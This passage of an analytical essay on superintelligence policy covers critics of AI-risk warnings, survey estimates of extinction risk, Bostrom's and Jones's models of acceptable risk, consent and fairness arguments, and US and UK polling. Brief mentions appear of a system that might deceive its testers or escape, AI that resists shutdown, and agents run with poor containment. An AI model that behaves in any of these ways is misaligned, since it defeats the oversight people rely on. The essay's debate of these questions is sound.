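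They also argue that limits on access won't last. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, but AI has no equally hard physical bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A single cheaper training method could defeat the system of controls. They fear that governments would respond by taking ever wider powers over research and publishing. As a precedent, they cite the United States' past restrictions on encryption software, which later made online banking possible.

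This is a better argument against restricting finished models than against stopping the most advanced training. If the leader stopped, followers would have less to copy, and advanced chips are also a physical bottleneck, though a weaker one than uranium. Resilience helps only with disasters that leave somebody able to recover. Screening DNA orders is worth doing on anyone's view, but it would not satisfy someone who expects the first serious failure of a superintelligence to be irreversible.

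### What the progress of 2026 changed

In the same reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They accept that new models could give attackers the advantage for a time, that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that limiting access might help in the short run. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on that work.

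The next day, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues, examined Google's claim that AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They noted that the prompt ran to thousands of lines. Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing software. But they accepted "mounting evidence" of agents working on some tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

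Both posts came before the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. The two writers have not abandoned their view, and a forecast about decades is hard to refute in a year. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who shares some of their scepticism, responded to the attack in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He blames OpenAI for adding dangerous features to ordinary agents, removing restrictions and running them with poor containment. He thinks developers who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way.

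He may well be right about the carelessness, but that doesn't make superintelligence a fairy tale. People who fear it also expect developers in a race to be careless. The claim that AI's progress is only hype has become much harder to defend since OpenAI published proofs that a computer can check. No result from 2026 amounts to superintelligence, so people can still reasonably doubt that it is close.

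### Who benefits from talk of inevitability

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, focuses more on how forecasts of superintelligence benefit the people who make them than on whether they are true. He calls talk of superintelligence an "apparatus of power". He argues that executives who warn of a terrible machine while building it can present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that conveniently requires huge investment, little regulation and decisions made by a few people.

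Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, that presenting superintelligence as inevitable limits the debate to how to align it, so citizens never get to ask which kinds of AI they want. They also suggest that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about. If AI stays under control, profits are safe, and if everyone dies, profits don't matter, whereas rules about workers' rights or energy use could cost the company money next year.

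In a 2015 email to Musk, Altman called AI unstoppable without giving a reason, which fits this account well. But MIRI and the Future of Life Institute warn of superintelligence because they think governments can still stop it. The companies also don't all ask for little regulation. Amodei wants laws that would bind Anthropic, and other critics accuse him of wanting too many. A forecast can also be true even if it benefits the people who make it, as when a smoke alarm company warns about house fires.

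Many of the people who give the warnings have no AI product to sell. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that academics, politicians and charity workers signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Hinton left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. People who don't sell AI can still have an interest in the warnings, since campaign groups raise money and authors sell books, and Uuk himself works at the Future of Life Institute. But these interests can't explain why so many people with secure university posts agree with the warnings.

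### Whether warnings distract from present harms

O'Sullivan also complains that a hypothetical catastrophe draws attention away from real victims, such as warehouse workers whose every movement an algorithm tracks. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made a similar case. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is a fair question, but researchers can test whether people do care about both.

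Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

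The table shows the effect of reading the existential headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one shown if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it because they ran many tests.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
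| AI's ability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
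| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't consistently make them less worried about anything else. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The third experiment didn't reproduce it, and a rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect there between about −0.2 and +0.4, so a fall as large as 0.42 is unlikely. Every group in that experiment thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

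That is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that frightened readers stop caring about biased software. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, and weaker still about how institutions respond. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a research overview, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

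The evidence on institutions is thinner, but it also gives the claim little support. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as future systems. Swoboda and colleagues also cite Grunewald (2023), who found that searches for AI ethics, and funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. O'Sullivan replies that the order's strongest requirements applied to the largest models, so a law can mention present harms and still do little about them.

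A trade-off is most likely in money and staff time, because neither can be used twice. AlgorithmWatch's paper reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336m to AI safety research. People harmed by today's AI lost out only if some of that money would otherwise have gone to them, and the foundation, which also funds malaria nets, might have bought more nets instead. The trade-off is harder to dismiss in government. Britain set up a taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, to concentrate on extreme risks, and while its experts work on those, they can't investigate the software that tracks warehouse workers. Someone else has to do that, and experiments with headlines can't show whether anyone has been given the job.

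## How much risk the benefits would justify

Suppose superintelligence could either cure most diseases or kill everyone. Whether the cures would be worth the danger depends on how likely each outcome is and on whether we count the interests of people who don't exist yet. Many researchers have published estimates of the danger, but far fewer have tried to work out how much of it would be worth accepting.

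### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reproduces the main question from the 2023 survey. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Among the 1,321 people who answered, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

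In the latest round, from December 2024, the median rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. It analysed answers from 1,580 researchers, though not all answered this question. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

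Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In 2023 the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a complaint that simply asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI might cause it.

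The result depends even more on who answers. Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and people at frontier developers are probably underrepresented because their companies now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median of about 50% on a very similar question, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend. At the other extreme, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a Forecasting Research Institute tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave about 0.4%.

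Researchers who speak publicly tend to give higher figures. Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, says about 50%, without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

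Some reports of "catastrophe" refer to something much smaller. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) thought that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. In that study, a million deaths or a loss of $100bn would count as a catastrophe.

### What the estimates leave out

All these figures are opinions. A weather forecaster who often gives a 10% chance of rain can check whether it rains on about a tenth of those days, but nobody can check a 10% chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has built one. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Agreement among estimates doesn't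 make them much more reliable when people have read each other's answers. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, but the models had probably learned from the published surveys.

The survey also doesn't measure the risk that someone deciding whether to build superintelligence needs to know, because its question covers futures in which nobody builds it. If a researcher thinks there is an even chance that someone will build it, and that AI is otherwise harmless, her overall estimate of 10% implies a 20% risk if it is built. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment. People who permanently lost control of their future might still live long and comfortable lives, which would matter a great deal to someone who mainly wants to avoid dying.

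### Bostrom's surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die eventually unless medicine improves enormously. A patient with severe heart disease may sensibly accept a high risk of dying during surgery if the operation could give her many more years.

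Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, on which outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, in this case those alive today. On this view, extinction is terrible because billions of people would die early, but people who are never born as a result lose nothing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without it and 1,400 years with it. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

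(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so a person of median age has roughly 40 years left. In rich countries, about 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine could keep everyone's risk at that level forever, people would live about another 1,400 years on average, and most deaths would come from accidents, violence and suicide. The 1,400-year figure assumes that superintelligence could make such medicine possible.

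A 97% break-even point doesn't mean anyone should accept a 97% risk, because waiting might reduce the risk. In the same way, a patient who would rather have a dangerous operation than none may still want to wait for a better surgeon.

### When to launch

Bostrom's next model allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but about 2.5% of people die each year while they wait. They should keep waiting as long as another year reduces the risk by more than it costs in deaths. In his notation, they should launch once the risk has fallen to:

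(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the present death rate (1/40), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year whom a launch would have saved.

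The table gives the wait, in years, that this formula implies.

| Annual reduction in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 14.3 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour a short wait. When progress is fast, the work is soon done. When it is slow, people would die waiting for little improvement. Strangely, this means that launching at once with a 50% risk of extinction can be the best choice under the model because safety researchers are making too little progress in reducing the risk. That makes sense for a dying patient whose surgeon isn't improving, but less sense if people could find better researchers or a different treatment.

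### Discounting and risk aversion

So far the model has given equal weight to a year of life in the thirtieth century and a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom tries making each year worth 3% less than the one before. This lengthens the wait, from 9.4 years to 11.3 if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between launching now and never launching. A 3% annual discount rate makes 40 expected years worth about 18 and 1,400 expected years worth only about 33, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. If life after superintelligence were twice as good as life now, the break-even risk would rise to 72%. If the improvement is large enough, discounting can even favour an earlier launch, because impatient people don't want to wait for the better life.

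People may also value their hundredth extra year less than their first. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom accounts for this with a standard formula in which the value of a life grows more slowly than its length. He sets the formula's curvature at 0.26, a figure taken from studies in health economics. In the now-or-never model, this adjustment lowers the break-even risk only to 93%.

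He concludes that risk aversion doesn't change the result much, but that depends on the curvature he chose, 0.26. At that value, people would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years, which seems reckless. With a curvature of 0.9, the break-even risk for building superintelligence would be about 30%. Nobody knows which value is right for lives of many centuries, since nobody has ever had to choose between such lives.

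### The old, the sick and the poor

Some people lose much more than others by waiting. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by Bostrom's formula someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with 70 years left should want to wait 14 years. Poor people also have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain from abundance.

Many philosophers think that helping the worst off matters more than giving the same help to people who are doing well, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching superintelligence earlier, because the old and sick can't wait and people in misery have least to lose.

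One objection is that old people have already had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but it doesn't show that they would accept a risk to their grandchildren's lives to do so.

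### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom's more detailed models divide the time before AGI is fully deployed into two phases. In the first, nobody can build AGI yet, so researchers have to study weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists, and researchers can test it and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress on safety for the first weeks or months of the second phase, fairly fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

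If that is right, a month of delay is worth most just after AGI becomes possible. In the models, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gave a similar reason for slowing down in 2026 rather than in 2023, when AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

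The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers find. In one model, they run a new test each time they reduce the risk by another 20%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. They still help because developers can launch sooner after several passes and wait longer after failures.

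The burst of progress is an assumption. MIRI would expect the opposite, because it thinks a system powerful enough to be worth studying may deceive the people testing it or escape. The advice to be swift is also easier to follow than the advice to be slow, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to move fast, but being slow requires them to hold back a finished product. Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because no government has to enforce it. But he accepts that leads are now only a few months long, so many of the pauses he recommends would require competitors to cooperate.

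He lists many ways in which a longer pause imposed by governments might backfire. For example, research could move into secret military projects, better chips could accumulate and make later progress more sudden, or a temporary ban could become permanent. He therefore says his analysis on its own doesn't support any particular policy. Replying to critics online, he added that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex moral view and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies.

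### The impersonal view

On an impersonal view, possible future lives count as well, whoever would live them. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that if people eventually settle other star systems, a vast number could live there, and every second of delay means that some never will. He estimated that delaying settlement of the galaxies nearest to ours loses about 100 trillion potential lives a second, even if those people would be ordinary biological humans.

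He concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a long delay would use up only a tiny part of the time available, while extinction would lose all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to ten million years, which is 1% of that time.

The two views can imply very different delays given the same facts. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait about eight months on the person-affecting view. On the impersonal view, assuming a future of a billion years, they should wait about 160 years, because until then another year of safety research would be worth more than the year lost to delay.

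The case for waiting that long assumes that nothing else will destroy humanity in the meantime. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares the one-off risk from superintelligence with the dangers that build up while people wait, which could include nuclear war and engineered diseases. If these dangers had a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, the best wait in the same example would fall from 160 years to about 29. Someone who cares about the distant future can therefore favour building superintelligence fairly soon, but only if they think the world without it is very dangerous.

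### Jones's growth model

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024) how much risk economic growth would justify. In his basic example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can run the AI for as long as it likes, then switch it off and keep the gains. He measures how good a year of life is with this function:

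u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is how much a person consumes in a year and ū is the value of being alive. The exponent γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption is worth the same. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before.

Society should stop when 10% more consumption is no longer worth a 1% risk of losing everything. This happens when a year of life is worth ten times what a person consumes in a year. Jones estimates that the ratio is about six in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more goods but still only one life, and it rises faster when γ is higher.

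| γ | How long AI should run | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6-fold | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3-fold | 2.4% |

A small change in γ is therefore the difference between accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction and switching the AI off within five years. Economists commonly use all three values, so the model doesn't determine how much risk to take. But it shows why great wealth may be a poor reason to risk extinction. If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would make life only a sixth better than it is now, so no economic boom could justify a single gamble with more than a 14% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the limit is about 8%.

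An extra year of life, however, doesn't lose its value just because people are already rich. If AI doubled everyone's remaining life, that alone would justify a risk of up to 50%, as long as every year counted equally. Jones finds that society should accept much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. The case for taking a large risk therefore depends mostly on how many years medical advances from AI would add to the lives of people who are already alive.

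### Children and the survival of humanity

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom's paper shocked people who knew him as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. He notes that it sometimes recommends an immediate launch even when the risk is 95%, though in the formula used above this happens only when safety research makes almost no progress. Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks that stating the person-affecting assumption doesn't excuse Bostrom, who chose to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. Bostrom had, however, already published the impersonal argument in 2003.

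Häggström's most important objection is that the models count people's welfare but not most of their preferences. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked, would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and would think the question absurd. That is a guess. Many people accept bigger risks from surgery, but a patient chooses surgery for herself, and her family survives if it goes wrong.

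Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment", made the related point that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that concern for relatives can favor either delay or speed. A grandfather might accept a delay for his grandchildren's sake, and they might want to hurry for his. This reply works for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out the grandchildren people hope to have one day and the wish that somebody will be around to remember them.

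Another critic argued that governments already care about future people, since they plan decades ahead for climate change and store nuclear waste to stay safe for centuries. Bostrom answered that they spend far more on their present citizens and leave large debts to later ones. He is right about the spending, but it is weak evidence of how much people care about avoiding extinction, since parents who save nothing for their grandchildren might still be horrified at the thought of never having any.

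A simple extension of his model shows how strong this concern would have to be. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as the 40 years she has left. The break-even risk falls only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years is still far more than the equivalent of 80 years she would be risking. To bring it down to 10%, she would have to value humanity's survival as much as about 12,000 years of her own life. People who would give up any length of life to prevent extinction might value it that much. Ordinary concern matters more if future years are discounted. With a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk falls from 44% to 28% if she values humanity's survival as much as her own remaining life.

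### The assumed medical gains

Bostrom's basic model assumes that superintelligence either kills everyone or gives them about 1,400 more years of life. A well-behaved superintelligence might do neither, because it might find ageing harder to cure than he expects, or its treatments might arrive too late for people who are old now. Medicine might also defeat ageing without superintelligence. The table shows how the break-even risk changes when every year counts equally.

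| Assumption | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is certain to defeat ageing if it doesn't kill everyone | 97% |
| It has a 10% chance of defeating ageing in time, and otherwise changes nothing | 77% |
| It adds 20 years to everyone's life | 33% |
| It has a 1% chance of defeating ageing in time, and otherwise changes nothing | 25% |
| It is certain to defeat ageing, but medicine would have a 50% chance without it | 49% |

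Someone can therefore be very sceptical about a cure for ageing and still accept a large risk on Bostrom's terms, which makes his argument stronger than it first appears. But the result depends heavily on a tiny chance of a very long life. In the row with a 1% chance, 99 people in 100 would gain nothing even if the launch went well, yet a one-in-four risk of killing everyone would still be acceptable under the model.

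Some outcomes could also be worse than death. One critic feared that a few powerful people would align superintelligence to themselves and use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's simple models don't include such an outcome, and adding it would lower the acceptable risk. But he points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would raise the acceptable risk.

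### The option of waiting

People who delay superintelligence could use the time for more than safety research. Critics suggested developing treatments for ageing with ordinary biology or narrower AI, improving human intelligence, or preserving people's bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. One complained that Bostrom calculates optimal delays in great detail but never estimates how likely biotechnology is to defeat ageing over the next few decades.

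If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence. He is less hopeful that this will happen. He wrote in reply that progress on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone has signed up for preservation, although it may already work. War or some other disaster could also destroy civilisation before the research is finished.

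These reasons count more against relying on a cure for ageing than against looking for one. A treatment that gave people another 20 healthy years would help them whether or not anyone built superintelligence, and they would lose less by waiting until superintelligence was safer. Someone who cares only about people now alive and someone who cares about the next billion years could both support funding the research.

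## Who has the right to decide

Even if a company could prove that superintelligence was worth the risk, it might have no right to take that risk on everyone's behalf. Someone who secretly bets a stranger's savings at favourable odds wrongs that person, even if the bet wins. A developer that launched a superintelligence would be betting the lives of more than eight billion people, nearly all of whom it had never asked.

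### Consent

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery, but a surgeon needs the patient's permission. In 2023, Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* objected that "a handful of CEOs have decided, on behalf of everyone else" that AGI should exist.

Scientists have made decisions like this before. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They concluded that it couldn't and went ahead without asking the public. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said he would have stopped if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade is over 30,000 times higher, though it covers the whole industry rather than a single launch.

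Developers can't be required to get everyone's consent. People already impose small risks on others without asking them all. Drivers endanger pedestrians, airlines fly over houses, and anyone with a gas cooker puts the neighbours at slight risk. If everyone on Earth could veto a project, and each person had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 8,000 people would veto it. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't get everyone's consent either, because some dying people would object to waiting, hoping it could save them.

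### What makes a risk fair

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people have a right not to have others put them at risk. In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), he argues that a risk is still acceptable if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. He later added that people should have as much influence over a risk as they can without losing the benefits that justify it.

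Road traffic roughly passes this test. A pedestrian runs a small risk from cars, but she benefits from the ambulances and delivery vans that use the same roads, and when she drives she puts others at the same kind of risk. Drivers must carry insurance, so she can claim money if one of them injures her. She can also vote for a lower speed limit.

If superintelligence were built, a farmer in Malawi would face the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, but he imposes no comparable risk on her and can't vote for the legislators who might restrain the company. He might benefit enormously from new cures, but an AI company can't promise that he would get them, because it doesn't run his country's hospitals.

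The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. A person could reasonably reject a principle that lets any company endanger everyone whenever it expects a good result. She could reject it even if she trusted the most careful developer, because it would also permit all the others to act. If a launch would be a mistake, and each of nine developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. Real developers see much of the same evidence, so their mistakes would overlap and the true figure would be lower, but the most optimistic developer would still decide for everybody as long as any of them could act alone.

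### Why compensation fails

A chemical plant that has to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful, and its neighbours receive compensation if it isn't. After human extinction, nobody could pay or receive it. Liability laws, which Amodei supports, could still discourage smaller disasters, but they give a company no additional reason to avoid extinction.

A company could try paying people in advance for the risk. American regulators value a one-in-a-million reduction in a person's risk of death at roughly $13. At that rate, a 1% risk would cost $130,000 a person, or about $44tn for 340 million Americans. That is nearly 30 times Anthropic's value when it went public, and the other 96% of humanity would still be unpaid. People usually want more money per unit of risk as the total risk grows, and many would refuse any sum if their children might die too.

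### The people whom delay harms

People who want to build superintelligence soon can reply that delay is also imposed on people who never agreed to it, such as those with fatal diseases. Building soon and delaying can even result in the same number of expected deaths. On average, a 1% chance of killing everyone alive would kill as many people as die in about 16 months at the present rate, and a superintelligence might in theory have prevented all of those deaths.

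A government that bans superintelligence stops someone else from helping people with fatal diseases, like a bystander on a beach who holds back a swimmer trying to rescue a drowning man. This counts against the argument that a reckless developer would kill people, while a cautious government would only let disease kill them.

It is sometimes right to stop a rescuer. Police may stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, because the patient has no right to be saved in a way that kills other people. Similarly, a dying woman can accept a dangerous drug for herself but not for her neighbors. The most important difference between launching superintelligence and banning it is that a launch would expose people to a new danger, whereas a ban would deny them a benefit that nobody could give them without endangering everyone else.

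Launching superintelligence should require much wider agreement than delaying it, because a government can lift a ban but extinction is irreversible. A government can also help the people who lose by waiting, for example by paying for more research into their diseases or speeding up access to narrower medical AI. But the delay is final for anyone who dies while the ban is in force, so a government that chose it would owe the sick a serious effort to find cures in other ways.

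### The Future of Life Institute's poll

The Statement on Superintelligence makes strong public support a condition for building superintelligence, and the Future of Life Institute published a poll alongside it. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. It found that 64% opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, this figure combines 30% who thought nobody should ever build it and 34% who would allow it once developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The institute says only 5% supported the present course of unregulated development.

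Hardin reports that Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the results. In the same poll, 16% thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and another 16% had no clear position. People were also more favourable when asked about "unrestricted development" as one of several separate approaches. It was supported by 39% of those who knew least about AI. That group made up 15% of the sample, so these supporters alone were about 6% of everyone surveyed.

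The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) stresses that people would rather have oversight like that for medicines than let the industry regulate itself. But much lighter rules, like those for software, were also among the three most popular approaches. People could support several approaches, so the poll shows more clearly that they want regulation than which kind they want.

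### Independent polls

Most independent polls in 2026 asked about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) cover the pace of AI development, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also covers whether to stop it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports how people rated particular dangers. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, came closest to asking about superintelligence when it asked about the ban Sanders and Casar had proposed (Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*).

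| Pollster | Date | Sample | Subject | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure | Pew Research Center |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Temporary pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
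| YouGov for CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Slowing or stopping AI | Most would slow it, very few would stop it | CBS News |
| AP-NORC | Published October 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |
| Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* | October 2026 | US adults | Risk of human extinction from AI | 33% "high risk" | The Pulse of NH |

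Americans clearly want AI to develop more slowly, but it is less clear that they want to ban superintelligence permanently. Data for Progress asked about the pause and the ban together, so some supporters may have wanted only the pause. The CBS result is consistent with the Data for Progress result, since people can want to keep AI and still oppose superintelligence.

Polls outside the United States are scarcer, though Americans are only about 4% of the people a superintelligence would put at risk. In January 2025, YouGov polled more than 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, and 60% favoured outlawing AI "smarter than humans". Americans may be unusually worried about AI. When Pew surveyed 25 countries that year, half of Americans said AI made them more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

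### How wording and knowledge affect answers

In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 51% of Americans supported a pause in AI research, compared with 58–61% in YouGov's polls, and suggested that its own more neutral wording might explain the gap. Polls on competition with China differ more. Vox reports that in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, most people rejected five versions of the argument that America should build superintelligence before China does. But CBS found in 2026 that most Americans think their country must develop AI faster than China. Opinion may have changed in three years, but the earlier poll was about superintelligence and the later one about AI, which most people already use.

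Many people haven't made up their minds. When Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, 16% chose it. The AP-NORC results include almost no undecided people, yet nearly the same share thought AI was moving too fast. AP-NORC's additional answers were mostly "about right" or "too slow", which suggests that concern about AI's speed is fairly settled, more so than satisfaction with it.

Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to people before asking about it, since few would have had a firm opinion. The description listed scientific discoveries, but also the ability to "outmaneuver human organizations". The firm also tested people's knowledge of current AI. Among those who scored highest, 79% called possible extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored lowest. But the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist shutdown, so anyone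 who had followed the warnings would do well. People who described themselves as advanced or expert users were much more supportive of development, and 46% of them supported leaving it unrestricted.

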